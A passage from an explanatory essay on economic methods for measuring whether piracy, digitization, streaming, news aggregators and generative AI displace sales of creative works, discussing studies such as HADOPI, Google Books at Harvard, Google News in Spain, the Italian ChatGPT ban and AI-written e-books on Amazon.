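An experiment can remove that problem. Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2024), in *Internet piracy and book sales*, grouped similar books into pairs and had a specialist agency remove illegal copies of half the titles for a year. For the other half, they only recorded the copies that appeared. The takedowns made illegal copies harder to find. According to Good e-Reader, the published paper reports a small positive effect on sales that wasn't statistically significant in a conventional test. This doesn't rule out a modest loss from piracy, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Reimers. But it is a reason for caution about her 14 percent, since the experiment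 had the better comparison group.

#### What enforcement studies leave out

An enforcement study measures sales recovered, but calculating a displacement rate also requires the number of downloads prevented. Danaher and colleagues estimated that HADOPI added 90,000 track sales a week, but they didn't know how many downloads it had prevented. The displacement rate would be 0.9 if it had prevented 100,000 a week, but only 0.09 if it had prevented a million. The sales recovered are also likely to be fewer than the sales lost to piracy, since some people keep pirating or move to another site.

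Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf add that laws aren't passed at random, but where copyright owners have political influence. If such countries also have healthier music markets, some of the difference in sales may not be due to the law. Publicity is another difficulty. Visitors to Megaupload's old address saw a government warning about piracy, so Danaher and Smith could measure only the combined effect of the warning and the shutdown.

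### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers have drawn very different conclusions from this research. According to Copyright and Technology's *Yes, Piracy Does Cause Economic Harm* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office found bias or methodological problems in every study it examined and concluded that nobody could quantify the damage. The same article reports that Michael Smith and Rahul Telang reviewed the research and concluded that piracy does reduce sales. Both men also co-wrote the HADOPI study, which states that nearly all academic studies find significant harm.

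Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2015), in *Friends or foes?*, combined the estimates in a meta-analysis and argued that the literature as a whole fails to reject the hypothesis of no effect. The think tank ITIF (2015) cited the same paper as evidence of harm, because only a minority of the studies found no significant harm. Both statements can be true, but a count of papers ignores how precise each estimate is, and it can mislead if journals are more likely to publish clear effects. Failing to reject zero also doesn't show that the effect is zero, especially when the estimates vary this much.

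Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's 2016 survey is useful because they were the best-known sceptics. They accepted that most studies find some displacement, typically about 20 percent, with results ranging from no displacement, or even a gain in sales, to 30 percent displacement. Rob and Waldfogel cite a higher estimate of 0.42, which Hui and Png obtained from international data for the 1990s. Some of Rob and Waldfogel's own instrumented estimates were far higher.

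Estimates of lost sales also depend on the study's design. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found that studies tracking downloads of particular products tend to show little or no displacement, while surveys of individuals show much more. Studies of new laws tend to find short-term displacement. A Swedish study cited by Danaher and Smith found that enforcing an anti-piracy directive raised digital music sales by 48 percent and CD sales by 27 percent.

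A study by Hong (2013), described by Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, suggests why results can differ so much even with the same data. In a standard difference-in-differences estimate, file sharing accounted for the entire fall in record sales. But the makeup of the groups he compared had changed over the period. Once he allowed for that, file sharing explained only about 20 percent of the fall.

More recent work has not settled the matter. In the 2020 journal version of their meta-analysis, Tyrowicz, Krawczyk and Hardy still described evidence of both positive and negative relationships between piracy and sales. In *Digital piracy in times of Covid‑19* (2025), Mazzei, Martinelli and colleagues used a survey of consumers in 14 countries, covering music, films and series, games and books. The survey is much broader than Rob and Waldfogel's, but a larger sample doesn't by itself solve the problem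 that keen fans may both buy and pirate more.

The evidence that piracy displaces some sales is fairly good. A displacement rate of 0.2 is a reasonable central guess for music in the file-sharing era, but I wouldn't apply it to another medium or period without new data.

### What made piracy measurable

Even this much agreement would have been harder to reach if piracy were a different kind of substitute. Four features helped.

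A pirated file is nearly the same product as the one on sale. The sound quality may be worse and the cover art missing, but an illegal copy of an album contains the same songs. Rob and Waldfogel could therefore ask students what they would have paid for an album they had downloaded and get meaningful answers.

Researchers also know which title each copy might displace. One entry in Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's logs records a user downloading Kid Rock's "Devil Without a Cause". If that download displaced a sale, it was most likely a sale of that album, so the researchers knew which sales figures to check.

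Researchers can also count each download separately, at least in principle. They need that count to calculate a displacement rate, because without it they can measure only the change in sales. In practice the counts were often poor, as the dispute over the server logs shows, and many later studies relied on anti-piracy enforcement instead.

Researchers could measure sales lost to piracy because somebody could cut off access to free copies on a known date, in a particular country or for a particular title. On 18 January 2012 Megaupload held 25 petabytes of files, many of them films, and four days later nobody could download any of them. Danaher and Smith used sales before that week as a baseline and countries that had hardly used the site as a comparison.

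## Methods from digitization research: measuring when access raises sales

Free access to a work can raise its sales as well as reduce them. For example, someone might search online for a family name, find it in a forgotten county history and order a printed copy, a sale the publisher would otherwise have missed. Economists call this the discovery effect. It could do little to raise sales in much of the piracy research, which dealt with hit albums and films that people already knew about. It can do more with scanned books, streaming services and news aggregators (sites that gather headlines and excerpts from many outlets), because people use them to look for things.

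*Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2023) sets out two conditions for discovery to raise sales. The free version must lead people to works they didn't know, and it must be an imperfect substitute, so that some people who find it still want the original. Even then, sales rise overall only if the new buyers outnumber the people who settle for the free version.

### Scanning Harvard's library shelf by shelf

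In 2005 Google began scanning the books in several large libraries and making their text searchable. Harvard's Widener Library was wary of copyright suits, so it lent Google only books whose copyright had expired, which for American books meant those published before 1923. Anyone could read these books in full on Google's website.

The scanning took about five years. A Harvard official told Nagaraj and Reimers that the books left "shelf by shelf", with no selection by subject. The order matters because if Google had started with books that were becoming popular, their sales would have risen even without scanning. The library's records support the official's description. Google borrowed the books under a special account, so its loans show roughly when it scanned each one. In one part of the library, 73 percent of the books Google scanned were scanned in July 2007.

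Nagaraj and Reimers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a book's sales after scanning with the change for books that Google hadn't scanned. They gave each book its own baseline and allowed sales trends to differ between parts of the library. Many of the comparison books were newer titles still in copyright, and they acknowledge in their online appendix that the design assumes the two groups are otherwise alike. They got similar results when they compared only books that Google scanned at different times, and when they paired scanned books with unscanned neighbours on the shelf.

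The data included loan records for 88,006 books from 2003 to 2011, and US print sales for 9,204 of them. After scanning, loans at Harvard fell by about 5 percent. Sales to the general public rose by 4.8 percent, and the chance that a book would sell at least one copy in a given year rose by 7.7 percentage points.

Nagaraj and Reimers explain the contrast by pointing out that Harvard's readers already had specialist librarians and a good catalogue. Google's search helped them less, so they mainly gained a substitute for the printed book. That is plausible, but Harvard borrowers also differ from book buyers in other ways.

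The direction of the sales effect is more certain than its size. In a typical year more than half the books sold no copies, and a regression on the logarithm of sales can't include zeros, so Nagaraj and Reimers added one to every figure. They report that adding a smaller number produces a larger estimate. A Poisson regression, which can include zeros, gives a gain of about 35 percent, with a margin of error that just includes no gain. *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2019), an earlier draft, also reports a gain of about 35 percent.

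### Obscure books gained and famous ones did not

The effect varied widely with a book's earlier sales. Nagaraj and Reimers divided the titles by how many copies they had sold in 2003 and 2004, before the scanning began. About 92 percent had sold none, and these became slightly more likely to sell at least one copy. Sales of titles that had sold between 1 and 500 copies rose by roughly 36 percent. For titles that had sold more than 500, the estimate was a fall of about 12 percent, but the data were consistent with anything from a 28 percent loss to a 7 percent gain.

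The discovery effect predicts this, since people already know about famous books like *The Wealth of Nations*. Because of this pattern, counting how many books gained or lost sales can give the wrong answer about total sales. If the 12 percent fall is real, a book that sells 10,000 copies a year loses 1,200. About 33 books would have to rise from 100 copies to 136 to offset that loss.

Nagaraj and Reimers run into this problem when they estimate the benefit to publishers. They apply a 5 percent gain to the average book, which sold about 5,000 copies over the nine years, and get 250 extra sales, worth $3,750 in profit. But a small number of popular titles raise that average, and they found no gain for those titles.

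Their best evidence that scanning helps readers discover authors comes from books that Google did not scan. When Google scanned one of an author's books, sales of that author's unscanned, in-copyright books rose by about 11 percent. The Harvard project did not make those books free to read on Google's site, so the most likely explanation is that readers found an author they liked and bought more.

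Scanning also helped publishers discover books. It led to about two additional new editions per title each year, nearly all from independent publishers, and these account for about half of the increase in sales. Prices didn't fall, so publishers' revenue probably rose along with sales. However, anyone may reprint a book whose copyright has expired, whereas a new publisher would need a licence for a book still in copyright. Nagaraj and Reimers expect the effect on new editions to be smaller for books in copyright.

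### Converting streams into lost sales

Streaming can reduce unit sales while raising revenue, because the streaming service pays for each play. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) therefore asked how many Spotify streams displace one sale of a downloaded track, and whether those streams bring in more revenue than the sale would have.

Spotify published weekly figures only for the 50 most popular songs in each country. To estimate total streams, Aguiar and Waldfogel started from the $1 billion that Spotify paid to rights holders in 2014. At $0.006 to $0.0084 a stream, that payment implied 119 to 167 billion streams worldwide, about 11.2 times the number for the top 50.

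They then compared weekly track sales in the United States with top-50 streams from April 2013 to March 2015, adjusting for the time of year. Each additional top-50 stream was associated with 0.0813 fewer sales. Dividing by 11.2 gives about 0.0073 lost sales for each stream of any song, or one lost sale for every 137 streams.

Rights holders received about $0.82 from a track sale. The 137 streams that displaced one sale brought in $0.96 at $0.007 a stream, and about $0.82 at the lowest rate in Spotify's range. Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that Spotify had roughly no effect on the industry's revenue.

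They also estimated that every 47 streams replaced one pirated track. Those streams produced new income, since the pirated copy would have earned nothing. A service can therefore displace many sales without reducing revenue, because some of its users were not paying before.

The break-even result is fragile. The American data had no comparison country, so the estimated effect of Spotify includes any decline in downloads that happened as Spotify grew but had other causes. The piracy estimate came from a different dataset, which covered 21 countries in 2013. In that dataset, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that every 43 streams displaced one sale. Those streams would have paid only about $0.30, compared with $0.82 from the lost sale. The displacement disappeared when they left out the United States.

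In the published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) estimated the combined effect of several streaming services because the data could not separate them. The average payment was much lower, at $2.14 per thousand streams. At that rate, about 383 streams earn as much as one sale, but they again found that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

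### One song's gain can be another's loss

Aguiar and Waldfogel found the opposite for individual songs. Every 14 additional streams of a song went with one more sale of it. Popularity could easily explain this, as it does for downloads of hit albums, but even a perfect experiment on individual songs would leave another difficulty.

Pandora, an online radio service, ran an experiment in which it stopped playing certain songs in randomly chosen areas. Sales of those songs were 2 percent lower there. Because the areas were chosen at random, this is good evidence that playing a song raises its sales. But Pandora was still playing other songs in those areas, and listeners may have bought those instead. To learn whether Pandora raises total music sales, a researcher would have to compare places where people listen to Pandora more with places where they listen less.

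Stan Liebowitz, the critic of the German holiday study, had called this a possible "fallacy of composition" in research on radio. Airplay sells records, yet the American record industry collapsed while radio was spreading in the 1920s. (Record sales and radio then grew together for half a century, so the episode doesn't settle the matter.)

Each record label can therefore gain by having its songs played, even when all labels would earn more if none of them took part. Merlin, which represents independent labels, accepted lower royalties from Pandora in exchange for having its labels' songs recommended more often.

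Better data can also change the result for individual songs. In *Displacement and complementarity in the recorded music industry*, Ivaldi, Nicolle and colleagues used price differences between products across the whole French market from 2014 to 2017 and found that streaming displaces other consumption at the track level.

### When Google News closed in Spain

News publishers have long complained that people read the headlines on aggregators and never click through. Aggregators reply that they send readers to publishers. Spain provided a test when it passed a law requiring aggregators to pay a fee for excerpts that publishers could not waive. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect.

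Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, studied the browsing records of Spaniards who used Microsoft products. They matched 2,317 Google News users with 2,317 non-users who read similar amounts and types of news after Google News closed in Spain. They then compared what the two groups had read before the closure.

The Google News users had viewed about 10 percent more pages on publishers' sites. This estimate assumes that Google News had no lasting influence on its users. If it had introduced them to sites they kept visiting, the true effect would be larger.

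Small outlets received nearly all of the benefit. Google News raised page views by about 26 percent at outlets outside the top 20 but had no statistically significant effect on total page views at the top 20. It did change what people read at the large outlets, where they viewed about 20 percent more articles and 14 percent fewer home pages. Home pages earn a large share of advertising revenue, so Google News could reduce a big newspaper's revenue without reducing its total page views.

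Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, compared Spanish news sites with French ones and found that the closure of Google News in Spain reduced daily visits by 8 to 14 percent, with larger losses at outlets that had fewer visits. They also found signs that advertising revenue fell.

Calzada and Gil's 2016 draft shows how much the comparison group matters. Simple comparisons with France put the fall at 17 to 20 percent, but the estimate shrank to 11 percent once they allowed for different trends in the two countries. About three weeks after the closure, the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* sent many French readers to news sites, which made Spain look worse by comparison.

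The two studies differ on whether Google News reduced direct visits to publishers' sites. Athey and colleagues found that its users went directly to those sites less often while it was open. In Calzada and Gil's 2016 draft, direct visits fell by 14 percent after it closed, which suggests no substitution. Athey and colleagues have the better evidence because they could follow individual readers, whereas Calzada and Gil had to infer daily direct visits from monthly averages.

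### Disputes over excerpts

The dispute in Germany was about how much of an article Google could show. In October 2014 Google stopped displaying longer excerpts and images from publishers that refused to license them for free. Calzada and Gil found no significant loss of visits across all these publishers, but visits to sites owned by Axel Springer, one of the largest, fell by 8 percent. Axel Springer gave in after two weeks. Its chief executive said that traffic from Google News had dropped by almost 80 percent, so visits from one source can fall sharply while total visits fall only modestly.

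A contract dispute in the United States produced a similar test. In December 2009, Google News stopped carrying new Associated Press stories, while Yahoo! News continued to carry them. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, compared where each aggregator's users went next. After the stories disappeared, Google News users' odds of going on to a news site fell by 28 percent relative to those of Yahoo! News users. Local and well-regarded national news sites accounted for the drop.

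Google had been showing a large part of each Associated Press story, and people had still gone on to read more elsewhere. But Chiou and Tucker could see only the next site people visited, so their result doesn't show whether those people would have gone directly to a newspaper without Google News.

### Could a model's output lead people to the original?

None of these studies involved a generative model, but Nagaraj and Reimers's two conditions apply to one as well. The user has to learn which work the output draws on. Google Books showed the title and author of every book it found, and Google News linked to every article. A chatbot can do the same by linking to the history book it used to answer a question about canals. Without the link or a citation, the reader can't find that book or go on to the author's other books.

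Generated stories, songs and pictures usually come without a named source, and the developer may be unable to identify one. A user who asks for a story in a particular novelist's style can look up that novelist, but had already heard of them.

Recommendations are more promising, because a reader who asks a chatbot for novels like one they enjoyed may get titles they have never heard of. How much this helps authors depends on which titles the chatbot names. Google's search could turn up any scanned book that contained the right words, including one that had not sold a copy in years. A chatbot that mostly recommends famous novels would help the authors who have the least to gain from being discovered.

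A link also does little for sales if the answer already gives readers everything they wanted. Someone who enjoys a summary of how a canal was built might buy a book about it, but someone who only needs the date it opened has no reason to. Reference works therefore seem less likely to benefit from links than books people read for pleasure.

A developer could measure the value of links by showing them to randomly chosen users and tracking what those users visit or buy. Like Pandora's experiment, this test would leave the service running, so it could not show whether authors sell more than they would without chatbots. The developer would also have to count sales of books the chatbot did not link to, in case the linked books gained at their expense.

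## Find a comparison that isolates the effect of generative models

Economists could measure the effect of Google Books or Megaupload because they knew which titles people could get free, when that access began or ended, and which titles or countries it had hardly affected. They seldom know any of this about generative models. IPWatchdog adds that people often generate output on demand and use it in private, where researchers can't count it, and that developers don't share their usage data. Researchers have found other comparisons, but most measure something narrower than how much AI has reduced sales.

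### Where the older designs break down

Because an AI-written romance doesn't replace any particular novel, researchers compare whole markets instead of titles. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a website that sells stock images (ready-made photographs and illustrations) and treated each of 1,841 search keywords, such as "road rage", as a separate market. Only 8 percent of the images appeared under more than one keyword. Like the studies of anti-piracy enforcement, this kind of comparison measures a change in sales but not a displacement rate.

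ChatGPT also became available in most of the world at once, so few groups are unaffected. Researchers usually have to compare more exposed markets with less exposed ones, so they can't detect any loss that AI causes equally in both.

Buyers and creators can also switch markets. An illustrator who loses commissions for animal pictures may start drawing portraits, which adds competition to a market the researcher was treating as unaffected.

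Estimates go out of date quickly because the models keep improving. Early versions of ChatGPT were poor at mathematics, so researchers could use mathematics forums as a comparison group for programming forums. Models are now very good at mathematics, so that comparison no longer works. Researchers can at best estimate the effect separately for each period and state which models people were using, because an average over 2023 to 2026 may not describe any of those years.

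Other events coincide with the spread of AI. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is the standard example of a site that lost visitors to ChatGPT. Stack Overflow (2023) attributed a 14 percent fall in traffic in April 2023 mostly to people trying GPT-4, but noted that changes to search algorithms also affect its traffic and that the pandemic had caused spikes in some kinds of question. According to Similarweb, traffic had been falling since the beginning of 2022, well before ChatGPT came out. The size of the fall was also in dispute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* describes an analysis that put it at about 50 percent, or 35 percent after allowing for a change in how Google Analytics counted visits.

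### A bad comparison group can bias the estimate either way

Suppose AI reduces sales of romance novels by 20 percent and nothing else affects them. A researcher who doesn't know this estimates the effect using difference-in-differences, with historical fiction as the comparison genre.

If AI also reduces sales of historical fiction by 8 percent, the researcher reports a loss of 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points, which is too little. If historical fiction instead gains 5 percent because romance readers get tired of sifting through AI books and switch genres, the researcher reports 20 + 5 = 25 points, which is too much. In general:

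estimate = effect on the exposed genre − effect on the comparison genre

The estimate is right only if the last term is zero.

The researcher can't tell from the sales figures alone which situation applies. If sales of historical fiction fell by 8 percent because people read less after the pandemic, and romance would have fallen by 8 percent for the same reason, then AI accounts for only 12 points of the fall in romance and the estimate is correct. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs other evidence, such as a count of AI-written books in historical fiction.

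The error matters even more when estimating the loss across the whole market. If the two genres were originally the same size, AI reduces their combined sales by 14 percent in the first case and by 7.5 percent in the second, yet the second case produces the larger estimate.

### Dates when AI work enters or leaves a market

The website that Goldberg and Lam studied announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images, and began accepting them six months later. It excluded AI images from markets for images of brands such as Starbucks, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 ordinary markets with 395 branded ones that were subject to the same site-wide changes.

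The comparison is valid only if the two kinds of market would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Even then, it measures only part of the total effect, the part that comes from letting the shop sell AI images. If designers stop buying stock images because they can generate their own, sales may fall in both kinds of market, and the comparison subtracts that loss.

In the six months before the site accepted AI images, the announcement itself reduced output of other images by about 14 percent in the ordinary markets relative to the branded ones. A researcher who treated those months as normal would use a baseline that was too low.

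Bans on AI-written answers offer the reverse test, but their effects are harder to interpret. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Stack Exchange communities that had introduced such bans by April 2023. The number of questions rose by 13 percent relative to similar communities without a ban. Ma and colleagues warn against concluding that AI had previously reduced the number of questions by a similar share, because a ban doesn't restore the conditions that existed before ChatGPT. People could still ask ChatGPT instead, and some may have come to the communities precisely because the answers now came from humans. The communities also chose whether to ban AI, and those that did perhaps acted because it was causing them more trouble than it caused others.

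A ban without a comparison group provides even weaker evidence. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that about 4 percent fewer human artists posted their first work on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, in early 2023 than a year before, and that the number recovered after Pixiv tightened its AI rules that May. Other changes during those months could explain both the drop and the recovery.

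A better date for the comparison is October 2022, when hackers leaked the company NovelAI's image model, which produced only anime-style pictures. China had no image generators of its own at the time, and people there had trouble using foreign ones. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) compares orders for anime characters with orders for wallpapers on a Chinese site where people commission artists.

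Zhang and colleagues list three conditions for such a comparison. The model must reach the exposed market only after the chosen date, it must barely affect the comparison market, and the two markets must otherwise follow the same trend. The second condition is the most doubtful here. Anime artists who lost work could have started taking wallpaper commissions. Also, Stable Diffusion, the general image generator on which NovelAI had built its model, was already public and could produce wallpapers.

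### National bans and outages

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a stop to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Research on the ban shows that little can be learned from such a short one, even though it resembles the Megaupload shutdown in having a known date and unaffected neighbouring countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian users' finished software releases fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. A typical user made a release on only about 2 percent of days, and broader measures of output showed no statistically significant change.

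A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users. This time, less experienced programmers produced more during the ban, and experienced ones showed no systematic change in overall output. Because Easter followed so soon, there were only four working days of data from the ban. Italians could also still use rival chatbots and GitHub's own coding assistant, or get around the block with software that hides a user's location. At best, the comparison measures the effect of making one popular product harder to use for a few days.

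*Beyond Code* (2025) uses the end of the ban as well as its start, with French or Portuguese programmers as the comparison group. Any effect of the ban should reverse once access returns. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares companies within Italy and finds that the share prices of those more exposed to AI fell by about 9 percent relative to the less exposed. News that affected all Italian companies equally can't explain that gap. Share prices also react immediately, but they reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

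Outages are shorter still, but there are many of them, so an unrelated event on any one day affects the result less. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during those outages, according to Singapore Management University, where Cheng and Lin work. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 full outages during trading hours in 2023 and 2024.

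The same method could show whether people visit an encyclopedia more in the hours when ChatGPT is down. It would require the timing of outages to be unrelated to demand, but a big news story could both overload ChatGPT and send people to reference sites. It would also miss readers who wait an hour and ask ChatGPT then. Neither outages nor a four-week ban would reveal much about books, because AI-written novels stay on sale while the model that wrote them is offline.

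### Languages, genres and households with different exposure

Google made AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, standard for American users in May 2024 but did not begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, therefore compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with search visits to the same articles in German and French. Because the articles are matched, a burst of interest in a film, for example, affects both sides of the comparison, as long as the interest is international.

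Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google shows an Overview for only some searches. The estimated fall of about 5 percent is therefore an average over affected and unaffected visits, and the effect on people who saw an Overview was probably larger. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan decided against using visits from other websites as the comparison because Overviews may also reduce traffic to those websites, which would then send fewer people to Wikipedia.

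A related approach compares demand for works in languages that models handle well with demand in languages they handle badly. It assumes that demand in both groups would have changed in the same way without generative models, and that speakers of the badly handled languages don't just use a model in English. The difference in how well models handle the languages also shrinks as models improve.

Researchers can also rank genres by AI exposure. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2026) found that human-written books lost the most ground in the genres where AI text had spread furthest. But people who publish AI books choose their genres, which can bias the comparison. If they pick growing genres, it will underestimate the loss, and if they pick genres that established authors are already leaving, it will overestimate it.

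Measuring exposure before the models existed avoids that problem. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses the share of each household's browsing in 2021 that went to sites ChatGPT could easily replace. This share is an instrumental variable for whether the household had used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. It works only if browsing habits in 2021 have no connection with later changes in browsing except through ChatGPT use. A family that relied on homework sites in 2021 might have stopped using them by 2024 because the children had left school. Comparing households of similar age and income in the same area reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

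The size of the result is another reason for caution. One estimate implies that using ChatGPT made households spend about three and a half times as long online. Like Rob and Waldfogel's highest estimates, it is too large to take at face value.

### Randomized access

Random assignment controls for popularity, seasons and coinciding events together. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. When Google produced an Overview, people who could see it clicked on 38 percent fewer ordinary results than people whose extension hid it.

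Companies can run much larger experiments. In late 2024 The Washington Post showed an AI answer above the results to some of the people who searched its site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses data on 37,561 readers from this experiment, of whom 10,922 were in the group that got AI answers. The share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for this hardly changed the results, but it's worth checking that an experiment described as random produced similar groups.

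Keeping people in their assigned groups can also be hard. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's chatbot-style search for every query. Many dropped out, and others installed extensions to get round the restriction, so the researchers treat that group's results as exploratory.

The main limitation of these experiments is that, like Pandora's, they leave the rest of the market unchanged. They can show whether a reader clicks less, but not whether newspapers would publish more if nobody had AI answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers can't randomly assign whole markets.

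A bookshop could partly isolate the effect of generative models by hiding AI-written novels from randomly chosen customers and recording what they bought instead. But the customers who could see AI novels and those who couldn't might still affect each other's purchases. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments at an online retailer, notes that a change in some customers' purchases can alter the search results that others see. In the bookshop, customers who couldn't see AI novels might buy more human-written ones and push them up the rankings for everyone. Sales of human-written novels would then rise in both groups, so the experiment would understate displacement.

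### Estimating substitution without a clean comparison

When no good comparison exists, economists can use a structural demand model. They write down equations for how people choose between products, fit them to actual purchases, and calculate what people would have bought if the AI products had not been available.

In the simplest common version, called a logit model, reader i gets this benefit from product j:

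uᵢⱼ = vⱼ − α·pⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here v is the product's average appeal, p is its price, α is how much readers dislike paying, and e is the reader's personal taste. Each reader chooses the option with the highest benefit, which may be to buy nothing. With a standard assumption about how tastes vary, the share of readers who choose product j is:

sⱼ = exp(vⱼ − α·pⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(vₖ − α·pₖ))

The sum covers all the products, and the 1 stands for buying nothing.

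Suppose that out of 100 readers, 30 buy a human-written novel, 20 buy an AI one and 50 buy neither. If the AI novels disappear, the formula divides their 20 buyers between the remaining options in the ratio 30 to 50. By this calculation, 7.5 of them buy human-written novels instead, so the displacement rate is 7.5/20, or 0.375. This figure comes entirely from the market shares and the assumption about tastes, not from observing readers switch.

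The answer changes if the 100 readers belong to two groups of 50 with different tastes. Suppose that in the first group, 20 buy AI novels, 5 buy human-written ones and 25 buy nothing. In the second, 25 buy human-written novels, 25 buy nothing and nobody buys AI novels. The totals are the same as before. If the AI novels vanish, their 20 buyers split between human-written novels and nothing in the ratio 5 to 25. Only 3.3 of them choose a human-written novel, so the displacement rate falls to 0.17.

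To find out which version is closer to the truth, researchers need to see what people do when prices or the available products change. If a price cut on AI novels mostly attracts people who were buying nothing, displacement is low. But sellers don't set prices at random. An appealing book may cost more and still sell better, so researchers need an instrumental variable for price, such as a change in the seller's costs. Goldberg and Lam couldn't use this method to study prices because the website they studied charged the same for every image.

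Goldberg and Lam had detailed numerical descriptions of each picture, which could help a demand model predict that buyers will switch to similar images. The theoretical model in their appendix is much simpler. Each buyer looks at one randomly chosen image, and each artist makes one image. They use this model to work out when AI would expand or shrink the market, and they measure the effect by comparison with branded markets.

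A structural model can also describe who adopts AI. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) estimates how much different groups of people benefit from ChatGPT and how much using it teaches them about its value. To estimate lost sales from these results, researchers would still need to know what the same people stopped buying.

The calculation usually also holds the supply of human-written works fixed. If authors would have published more books or charged different prices without AI, researchers have to model those decisions too, which requires further assumptions.

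### Checks to look for

The two groups should have followed similar trends before AI arrived. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant drift between the languages in that period, but they had only five months of data from it, which isn't enough to be sure. They therefore also calculated how much the trends could have diverged afterwards for unrelated reasons without overturning the result. The result holds for a divergence of up to 40 percent of the largest earlier one in the comparison with German, and 35 percent in the comparison with French. That isn't a wide margin, since a divergence half as large as one that had already happened would leave the result statistically uncertain.

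A placebo test looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pretended that Google had introduced Overviews in March 2024, two months before it did, and found no significant effect. Agarwal and Sen's experiment includes a placebo test because many searches don't produce an Overview. In those searches, the two groups clicked about equally often.

The result should also hold with other comparison groups. English Wikipedia's search traffic fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German edition, 4.82 percent relative to the French and 16.53 percent relative to the Japanese. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give the Japanese comparison less weight because it covers fewer months and a very different readership. All three estimates suggest a loss, but they vary too much to treat 5 percent as exact. When a study uses several comparison countries, researchers can leave out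 one at a time, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did with Italy's neighbours.

Spillovers are the hardest problem to rule out. Goldberg and Lam repeated their analysis giving more weight to branded markets whose images looked least like those in the ordinary market, reasoning that buyers are unlikely to switch between very different pictures. The estimated fall in output of non-AI images shrank from about 20 percent to 13 percent, possibly because some artists had moved into similar branded markets. That would have made the first estimate too large, as in the example of readers who switch to historical fiction. But very different markets are also less likely to share trends, so the smaller estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

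## Measure displacement in the book market

Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell customers. Researchers therefore have to use AI detectors, software that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a passage. Two teams did this with Amazon e-books in 2026. They agree that AI books are numerous and mostly sell badly, but they seem to disagree about whether human-written books have lost sales.

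### Counting AI books from their previews

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books by searching Amazon month by month in 30 categories. Monthly releases held steady at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They then ran the 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through a detector made by Pangram Labs, and counted a book as AI unless the detector classed the whole preview as human.

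Almost no AI writing was detected in books released before 2023, which suggests that false alarms were rare. The AI share of new books was 23 percent in 2023, 34 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025. Applying those shares to total releases gives between 1.2 and 1.5 million human-written books in each of those years, compared with about 1.3 million in 2022. AI books have therefore mostly added to the total number of books rather than replaced human-written ones.

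Few people read the added books. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales data, so they used the number of customer ratings. Among books in the same category and month, those with AI text received 61 percent fewer ratings than those without. In an extreme case from their January draft, one author had 456 titles in the data, with 37 ratings in total.

Much of this gap reflects which authors use AI. Authors who published their first book after 2022 used it in more than 40 percent of their books, while authors who were already publishing used it in about 10 percent. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to 35 to 40 percent of its original size.

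Human-written books released after 2022 received about as many ratings as earlier ones, after adjusting for the books' age. Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT's launch released more books from 2024 on. In a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) add that the number of books these authors released without AI stayed stable. They conclude that AI has not displaced established authors.

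But that conclusion is about how many books authors publish, and someone who earns less from each book may publish more to make up the difference. The stable ratings are better evidence against displacement, but there was no unaffected market to compare them with, and ratings might have risen without AI.

### Turning ratings and ranks into sales

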